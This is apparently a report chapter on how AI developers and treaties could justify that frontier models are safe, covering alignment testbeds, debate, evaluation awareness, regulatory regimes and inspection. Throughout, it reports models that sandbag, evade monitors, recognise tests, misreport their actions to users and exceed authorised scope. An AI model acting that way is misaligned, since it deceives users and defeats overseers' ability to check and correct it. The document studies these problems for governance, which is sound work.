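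Deliberately misaligned models can supply that evidence. Developers train or instruct a model to misbehave and check whether their oversight catches it, a setup that Clymer and colleagues call a testbed. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model underperformed on purpose without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. The testers in the sandbagging contest described earlier also did badly. Such failures count heavily against a safety case, because oversight that misses planted faults will probably miss natural ones. A certifier would learn less if oversight caught the planted faults, since a system with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently.

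Evidence from inside the network depends less on a model's outward behaviour. Researchers record the numbers that pass through the network as it runs and look for patterns that go with, say, a false statement. Clymer and colleagues outline an argument of this kind, in which the system internally represents whether its actions are safe and testers learn to read that representation. But testers can check their reading only where they already know the truth, and a certifier cares most about cases where nobody does. It is also easier to find faults by reading a model's internals than to show that there are none. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to debug them and check their alignment.

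A developer could also make its case by showing that its training method reliably produces honest systems. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic aims for a clear and checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe, and describes a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety as probably infeasible.

### A worked example: debate

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of an alignment safety case that relies on a training method called debate. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. People may be unable to check research beyond their own ability, so the company trains the agent to argue with a copy of itself. One copy makes a claim, the other attacks it, and a human judge decides which one won. If the first copy claims that a new method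 makes models safer, the second might point out that it left out the runs in which the method failed. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

The argument has four claims, and each depends on a premise that researchers have not yet established.

| Claim | Support offered | Premise still lacking support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debating | Training rewards winning, and the agent explores enough strategies to find the best ones | The agent does not avoid some strategies during training, deliberately or otherwise |
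| An agent that debates well is mostly honest | Honest arguments win | Judges do not make systematic mistakes, and debaters can find the flaw in any false argument |
| The agent stays honest in use | Debate training continues during deployment | The training corrects any change before it does harm |
| The setting tolerates some errors | A single false result does little damage | The errors do not fall where they matter most |

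The step from debating well to being honest is probably the weakest. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with one false step that neither its opponent nor the judge can find in a reasonable time, so the judge would have no grounds for rejecting it.

An alignment-based argument depends heavily on how many errors can be tolerated. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments and has an independent 1% chance of falsifying each result. If sabotage needs at least 20 false results, its chance of success is about 0.3%. If one false result is enough, success is almost certain. And if the agent can choose which results to falsify, ten false results may do as much damage as twenty random ones. So the argument might suit an agent that runs many small experiments, but not one that could cause a disaster with a single act.

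Developers now take this kind of sabotage seriously. In its safety document for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes how a research model could alter evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, in contributions that look like ordinary work. The same document reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A debate-trained agent would have to disclose such obstacles reliably.

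A drafter can use the sketch's structure without adopting debate. A certifier could ask any developer which training method is supposed to make the system honest, why success in that training implies honesty, what keeps the system honest in use, and how many errors the setting can tolerate. If the developer can't answer one of these questions, its safety case has a gap.

### When the system recognises the test

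Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, weakens alignment evidence more than it weakens capability evidence. In a capability test, testers can respond by training the system on worked examples, as described earlier. This remedy doesn't work for alignment tests, because training a system until it misbehaves shows only that training can make it misbehave, not what it would have done otherwise.

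Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a system would misbehave when the stakes are high, and that a well-behaved system passes the tests 95% of the time. If a badly behaved system passes only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewers' estimate from 20% to about 1%. If it passes half the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 12%. If it recognises every test and behaves well during testing, it passes as often as a well-behaved system, and the estimate stays at 20%.

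The tests of Astra raise this worry. In one, OpenAI took difficult hacking exercises and planted a second answer in the surrounding test software, which a model could find only by going outside the exercise. Sol went after the planted answer most of the time, while Astra never did. But in about half of its attempts, Astra discussed in its written reasoning how it would be graded. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded from its own evaluation that, with so much awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about alignment either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

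A model that is aware of being tested can also look worse in the test than it is in production. OpenAI later studied models that reason a lot about how they will be graded, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, which suggests that a test can rank models even when it gets the absolute rate wrong. This is encouraging, but models ignore warnings often enough for researchers to measure the rate, while the failures a treaty is most meant to prevent may never have occurred.

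In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express. A treaty could copy this, but OpenAI counts only the cases where a model writes that it recognises a test, and Mowshowitz thinks Astra also recognises tests without writing so. A developer could therefore meet the threshold with a model that had only stopped mentioning the test.

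Making the tests harder to recognise would be better. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates the responses of any tools. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test, and an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a certificate that rests on such tests should not automatically cover the next model.

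### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did not always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done, and it also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

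The model had improved in another respect, becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it persist through obstacles. A certifier should expect this conflict to recur, because persistence is much of what customers pay for.

The decision shows that reviewers can reject a model because of an alignment test. With the middle set of numbers above, in which a badly behaved system passes half the time, a failure raises the reviewers' estimate from 20% to about 71%. They hardly need the calculation, though, because a model that misreports its actions in a test has already done something the rule forbids, whatever the reason. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently elsewhere.

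GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, illustrates the weaker side. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. He may be wrong about this model, but the scores alone can't show whether he is.

The precedent also has limits. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made the decision in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its customers is a worse product, so commercial and safety reasons supported the same decision. A treaty also has to work when a system serves its owner well but endangers everyone else.

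### Whether companies could meet a high standard

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has argued that companies have a less than 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years. By high assurance, he means something like a 0.25% limit on the existential risk a company imposes over its lifetime.

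His main reason is that nobody can gather enough evidence against scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. He considers an optimistic case, which he thinks is only about 15% likely, in which the system's design, experiments on other models and its observed behaviour all look favourable. Even then, he might put the chance of scheming at 3%. To reach 0.25%, a developer would have to cut that chance to about a twelfth. A control argument strong enough for a tenfold cut would fall just short, and he thinks there is a 40% chance that even this is infeasible without unacceptable sacrifices.

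AI systems could speed up the research, but Greenblatt expects them to contribute only about six extra years' worth of work in that time. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety case. The developer would also have to protect its models' weights from the most capable national cyber agencies, which he thinks no company is likely to manage in four years.

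He also doubts that companies that failed to make the case would stop, because the pause would last many years and ruin them commercially. He often would not want a relatively responsible company to pause alone, since it could use its systems to reduce the danger from less careful rivals.

The best reply is that a treaty changes the conditions he assumes. He sets aside a pause that governments impose on all the main developers, which he considers unlikely. If every developer stops at a cap, no company loses its place by waiting, and researchers can have more than four years. Company behaviour has also shifted somewhat. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. But OpenAI's pauses lasted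 weeks, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for years.

The reply does not address his point about evidence. More time helps only if researchers find methods for distinguishing a scheming system from an honest one. Without such methods, a reviewer's verdict depends heavily on how likely they thought scheming was before seeing the tests, and two rival states may start from very different estimates.

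A treaty could lower the standard instead. Greenblatt thinks safety cases that aim for a 5% risk are more feasible, though they would still need very strong security. But if a treaty allowed ten systems that each carried an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 40%, and governments would be unlikely to sign such a treaty.

### Whether the argument comes too late

Feakins and colleagues object to the way AI researchers use safety cases. In other industries, engineers develop the case from the start of design until they retire the system. Researchers writing about alignment mostly offer a justification once the model is finished and they no longer find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights are only one step.

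They also criticise the advice to turn safety arguments into hard standards. British regulation of this kind sets goals and lets developers argue how they meet them, because a fixed list encourages people to merely satisfy the list. They dislike the idea of reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, which safety authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected.

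Practice has moved towards them since they wrote. OpenAI now wants a written safety argument before certain training runs begin and, in OpenAI's words, requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". Apollo's new assessment inside the company also looks at how models came to behave as they do. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will examine:

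- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first of these provides much of the evidence that Feakins and colleagues want. A team of six will spend four months on the whole assessment.

But AI developers lack much of the knowledge that makes the aircraft argument work. An engineer can explain why a blade design survives a bird strike, whereas OpenAI could not immediately explain why GPT-6.1 Astra had become more deceptive and said it would look for the root cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Records of careful training are worth having because they help investigators after a failure, but they cannot replace tests of the finished system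 until developers can predict how a training decision will affect a model's inclinations.

The objection to hard standards is more difficult to answer in a treaty, because states that distrust each other need some rules that leave little room for argument. A treaty could address this by fixing the grounds for refusal and letting the developer make its own case for approval.

### What a drafter could write now

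A rule that permits a system on evidence of alignment can easily be too vague about the evidence it requires. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework required dependable evidence that a model was aligned enough not to begin the most dangerous tasks without explicit instruction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, points out that the company never said how to establish this or how much assurance it needed. The essay also objects that the revised framework seems to accept behavioural tests, or even the record of earlier models, as sufficient. Because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, two states could certify almost any system under a similar clause.

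Negotiators could already write a rule that rejects systems for failing alignment tests. It might read: "The agreed body refuses a certificate if independent testers, using tests that the developer has not seen, find that a system deceives users about its actions, exceeds its authority or interferes with oversight more often than the agreed rate allows. The developer must disclose every version it has tested. After a refusal, it must identify the cause before it applies again. Passing these tests does not entitle a system to a certificate."

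The agreed rate can't be zero, because every current system would probably fail. The rate should fall as systems become more capable. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each incident does four times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

If developers must disclose every version, they cannot keep training new ones until one passes and report only that one. If each flawed version has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is about 67%. Tests that developers have not seen also help prevent this. OpenAI already generates half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests with an attacker model that it did not use in training, and the inspecting body could do this for every test.

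Without a duty to find the cause of a failed test, a developer could train the model to do well on whatever the test measures. OpenAI planned to train GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model further, with rewards for correct behaviour. Those rewards might make it honest, or honest only where somebody checks. To find out which, the inspectors would have to run different tests from the ones it failed.

Even with these safeguards, a test used to reject systems catches clumsy deception more often than skilful deception, so repeated use will tend to let through the systems that hide best. Inspectors should keep comparing the results with independent measures of how much misbehaviour their monitoring catches. If recorded misbehaviour falls while deliberately misaligned models become harder to detect, inspectors should stop treating the falling rate as evidence of better alignment.

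Alignment evidence can still count towards permission in low-stakes settings, such as research in which people can repeat any important experiment. It can also support a control argument, since a well-behaved system puts less strain on its containment. A system that can cause a catastrophe in one act, and that nobody can reliably contain, cannot be certified under this rule. The treaty should state this explicitly, so that no inspector treats a good test score as grounds for certification.

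## What regulators already accept as proof of safety

No law or code in force requires a developer to show that its model is aligned. Existing laws and codes all let developers rely on inability or on safeguards, and most let them decide whether their own evidence is good enough. Treaty drafters will probably borrow from these texts, because governments more easily accept wording they already apply at home. The texts differ most in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

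### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models may pose "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is ten times the limit in the Scher draft, so the draft treaty would ban models at the size where the EU's extra duties begin. The Act requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks but gives little detail on how. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

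A signatory has to show that the risks from its model are acceptable. It first divides each risk into measurable tiers, which it must define by capability. The tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", but do not have to. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A signatory therefore has to measure the risk of losing control of a model by what the model could do, even though that risk also depends on what the model is inclined to do.

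At least one tier has to be above the model's current capabilities, so every tiered assessment contains an inability argument. The argument is sometimes narrow. For a model that can already help novices make known weapons, it may be only that the model cannot yet design new ones. Once a model reaches the highest tier, the developer has to define another above it.

A model that has reached a dangerous tier can still go on sale if it has suitable safeguards. The code's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and further training by attackers, and suit the way the developer releases the model. An argument that relies on these safeguards is mostly a control argument. Trained refusals are a small part of an alignment argument, but the developer doesn't have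 to show that the model would behave well without supervision.

Treaty drafters could copy several parts of the code:

- Testers have to try at least as hard as likely attackers to bring out a model's abilities, and guard against sandbagging.
- The safety margin has to allow for later improvement, weak tests and safeguards that fail.
- The developer has to state the conditions under which its justification would stop holding.
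- The developer also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

Setting an expiry date for a certificate requires estimates like the last one. But a company has to reassess its whole framework only once every 12 months, unless something prompts an earlier review. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time.

The code's security rules are too weak for rival states. A developer has to protect its weights from insiders, non-state attackers and any other attackers it expects. The code describes the non-state attackers as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer that doesn't expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to protect against one.

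Under the code, the developer must normally bring in independent testers, but it can go ahead without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

A developer can also avoid outside testing if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the developer must not know of any change in the model's propensities that would materially raise the risk. This exemption is based on inability, but signs of misalignment can rule it out. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more than its predecessor did, which might have disqualified it regardless of its benchmark scores.

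The developer makes the first judgement. It must give its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

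The EU will often reject a bad argument only after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. The code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market but only lighter tests during development, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may never get a full assessment.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists other duties in the bill, including reporting security incidents within 15 days, sharing internal assessments confidentially and protecting whistleblowers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion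 in damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident.

Because the developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, it could satisfy the law with any of the four arguments, even deference to an AI adviser. If it breaks its own framework or makes false statements about the risk, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million, but the state cannot block the model. That fine is trivial for the largest companies, so the law works mainly by making their promises public.

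New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban, in 2024. Politicians in both states gave up a limit on how dangerous a model may be but kept disclosure requirements for developers.

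Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could bring in someone other than the developer to examine the evidence. But if the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they cannot reject a framework whose thresholds are too lenient.

Courts may also end up judging safety. Mowshowitz reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. Some observers doubt that the case can survive a free-speech challenge.

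### One document for two sets of rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, is the company's published framework in California and the public summary of the fuller one that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including in ways that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document relies first on inability arguments. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability and tests each model for signs that it has reached a new one. It treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, the rule it later applied to Astra.

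When a model reaches a dangerous tier, OpenAI relies on safeguards instead. With advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, it decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. It may consult outside experts, but the document gives them no veto.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Treaty drafters should copy this fixed baseline. If testers instead compared each model with the best one already on sale, each small increase could look harmless. Four successive models that each raised a novice's chance of success by half over the one before would together raise it about fivefold.

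The tiers for loss of control are the least settled, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. They depend on how well a model can work alone, deceive people and avoid oversight. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring cannot reliably detect whether the model is escaping human control.

A control argument that depends on monitoring fails at the third tier by definition. OpenAI would then have to rely on isolation or alignment, and the framework does not specify what evidence of either would be enough. GPT-6 Astra may already be close to the second tier. It sometimes evades monitors, as described earlier, and although this falls short of reliable evasion, OpenAI would have difficulty ruling out the tier on that evidence.

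OpenAI's framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. The EU code requires these tiers, so either the fuller version of the framework contains them or OpenAI does not yet comply.

### Chinese frameworks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow lines as usual, but need stronger safeguards for one between the yellow and red lines. If a model crosses a red line, they should suspend its development or deployment.

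A developer can rely first on inability arguments and then on control arguments, but no argument is enough beyond a red line. This makes the framework closer to a cap than the European and American rules are. However, it is voluntary, and developers apply it to themselves. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers loss of human control, but it is also only guidance.

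China has binding rules that require behavioural testing before release, though mainly to control content. Providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment, and a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Chinese regulators are already used to asking for behavioural evidence, but a treaty would need a much stricter threshold, because a model that answered one in 20 requests for help with a pathogen would be far too dangerous.

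### Promises without a law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). These commitments address who checks a company but don't specify what the company has to prove.

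Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the Accord encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. He welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

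Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

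SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn companies' safety promises into specific requirements and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and some doubted that the US government's testing centre had the resources to keep up. The planners did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

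Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares the planned authority (SAFA) to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. The comparison is too favorable to SAFA, because the law requires most brokers to join FINRA and a federal agency supervises it. If SAFA has neither mandatory membership nor federal supervision, a company that fails its tests can leave. Accredited auditors would still be useful, because a future law could require developers to hire them.

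### Anthropic's two proposals

In October 2026, Anthropic staff showed members of Congress a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

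Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

Under this bill a developer would have to test its models and publish a safety plan, but the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, rather than the developer proving that it was safe. If testers could neither rule out a dangerous ability nor demonstrate it, the model would probably stay available. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, a judge would have had little evidence of danger to act on. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the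 leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused harm on the scale specified in the bill.

The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects to replacing those rules with federal transparency rules that have little enforcement. He thinks the bill is worse than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

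Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also considers Anthropic's bill weaker, mainly because it gives the government less power to make rules and order emergency shutdowns. But he calls it "pretty reasonable" and points out that a president could abuse those powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Governments negotiating a treaty will likewise worry that an inspecting body with the power to halt their companies' models could abuse it.

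On 30 November Amodei published a different plan, which is an outline of principles for legislation and not yet a bill. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop the training, use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
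- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a given level of ability without meeting matching safety and security standards.

Under the last principle, an inability argument is enough for a model below the threshold, but above it the developer has to show that its protections are good enough. A missing safeguard would justify a halt even if nobody could prove that a disaster was imminent. The first principle covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU code largely misses. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed, so Illinois could keep its audits.

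The waiting period would give researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. If a new generation arrived every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each model out of that research for half to three quarters of the interval. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, about 12% of the interval. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to protect its weights better and improve alignment.

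Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders support AI legislation. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House may resist.

### The answers compared

| Regime | What must be shown | Arguments that satisfy it | Who judges | If the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Risks are acceptable | Inability, or safeguards above a tier | The developer, then the Commission | The developer must not proceed; the Commission can order withdrawal and impose fines |
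| California | The developer has a safety framework and follows it | Any the developer chooses | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Fines, but no ban |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Any the developer chooses | The developer; a state office oversees | Fines, but no ban |
| Illinois | Compliance, with audits from 2028 | No type prescribed | The developer, then auditors | An adverse audit |
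| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | The model is below the red lines | Inability, then safeguards above a yellow line | The developer | Suspension, by choice |
| White House Accord | The company has internal controls and an outside auditor | No type prescribed | The company and its auditor | No legal penalty |
| SAFA, planned | Undecided | Undecided | Accredited auditors, perhaps SAFA | Undecided |
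| Anthropic's October draft | The government must show an imminent danger | The developer need not win one | Evaluators, the Department of Commerce and a federal judge | The model stays available |
| Amodei's November outline | Protections match the model's ability | Inability, then safeguards above a threshold | Public agencies or licensed testers | The authorities can block training or deployment |

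Evidence of alignment can help a developer under several of these regimes, usually as one safeguard among others. The EU code comes closest to requiring it. Its signatories must describe a model's propensities in their reports, and the code lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes as possible sources of risk. But a developer can still justify a release without arguing that its model would behave well without restraints.

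Regulators have good reason not to demand that argument yet, because the evidence for it is still weak. The omission becomes serious once monitoring stops working. OpenAI's third tier for loss of control describes that situation, and the EU and American rules contain no clear instruction for a regulator who faces it. A treaty could forbid training or using any system in that tier until an agreed body accepts evidence that the system is isolated or aligned.

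## Getting rival states to accept and check the argument

Companies write safety arguments for their own managers or for a regulator in a country where they do business. Under a treaty, the most important reader is a rival state, which has to consider that the evidence may be faked, while the developer's own government has to consider that inspectors may try to steal the model.

In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a process in which the developer would submit a safety case and a plan covering the model's design, its training data, the tests during training, the filters on its outputs and its permitted uses. An international body would approve or reject the case, and inspectors would check that the developer follows the plan. A developer might stray from the plan because it is technically difficult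 or expensive, or because it rules out profitable uses. If the case covers only AI research, for example, the developer can't use the system to run a pharmaceutical company.

### What an inspector has to check

Whichever argument the developer makes, inspectors need to know that the model they test is the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The enclave can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes. If the data centres that serve the model report the same fingerprint, they are running the tested version.

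Existing enclaves may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a small update changes a model's fingerprint, and developers update their models often, so a treaty needs a rule for small changes, such as a short repeat of the tests. The fingerprint should also cover the software around the model, since better tools can make the model more capable without changing its weights.

Inspectors also need to know that training happened as the developer described. They can re-run randomly chosen segments of the training record and compare the results. Suppose the record has 100,000 segments and inspectors re-run 300, which takes only 0.3% of the compute used for training. If the developer falsified 1% of the record, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the developer falsified only ten segments, inspectors would miss all of them 97% of the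 time. Missing those ten matters because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour, as the sandbagging contest showed.

The re-running has to be done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". To check the experiments in a safety case, they suggest either the same method or a log that nobody can secretly edit.

If the safety case relies on controls, inspectors have to check them wherever the weights are held. This is feasible only if the developer keeps the weights at a few secure sites, where inspectors can confirm that the monitoring is running.

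Most of this technology is immature. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for it. For example, inspectors could read the developer's code on site. States that want an agreement soon would therefore have to reveal more than states that can wait for better enclaves.

### What each argument gives away

| Argument | What inspectors need | Main secret at risk | How long they need it |
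|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | To run and further train the model in an enclave | How strong the model is | During tests, and again at each renewal |
| Control | To visit every site that holds the weights and attack its defences | How the defences work | As long as the system runs |
| Alignment | Training records, earlier versions and the model's internals | How the developer trains its models | From the start of training |
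| Deference | To examine the AI adviser as well | The adviser's weights | Before anyone relies on it, and after each change |

An inability argument exposes the least information, but a rival could still learn from a test of hacking skill how good the other side's cyber weapons might be. A state also won't want to reveal the unpublished software flaws it uses as test questions. An enclave can hide both the score and the questions by reporting only whether the model passed. But if the certificate's expiry date is calculated from the score, anyone who knows the formula can work out the score from the date. The parties could prevent most of this leakage by rounding the certificate's validity period down to one of a few standard lengths.

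A control argument shows inspectors how the developer protects an AI system that they might want to steal. The developer's government could reduce this risk by showing each inspector only part of the system, or by using inspectors from countries without a leading AI industry. Even then, a rival would probably want its own experts to attack the defences at least once.

Alignment arguments require a state to reveal the most, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence and inspectors have to look at how the model came to behave that way. This means examining its training data and methods, which a competitor would most like to copy. Scher and Thiergart describe a way around this, in which an AI system that both sides trust examines the secret material and reports only a verdict. Relying on that verdict is a deference argument, with the difficulties described earlier.

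States would therefore have to grant the most access just when the systems are most valuable to their armed forces. As systems grow stronger, inability arguments stop holding and developers turn to arguments that take more access to check. A government that would let inspectors test a weak model today might refuse to let them into its data centres two years from now. The parties should agree on all inspection rights when they sign, including those they don't yet need.

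### Looking for systems nobody declared

Even a perfect safety case for one model means little if the state is building another in secret, and a cap has the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors look for hidden development mainly by tracking AI chips, because data centres are too easy to hide. They estimate that a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 6 megawatts. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. The work that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years an equally powerful cluster would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

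A state could also split a large training run across small clusters. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together do the work of a 100,000-chip data centre, perhaps at a somewhat higher cost. Even if it cost 30% more, a state that wanted to break the treaty could easily afford it.

Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories can make the advanced ones. Inspectors would count existing chips, watch new ones leave the factory and check that they stay where their owners declared them. Some chips would still go missing, so a strict cap on training runs requires a much more complete count than a loose one. If a state owned a million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 10,000 would be missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would together reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the 2025 draft treaty, in about three days. A run 500 times larger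 would take them about four years.

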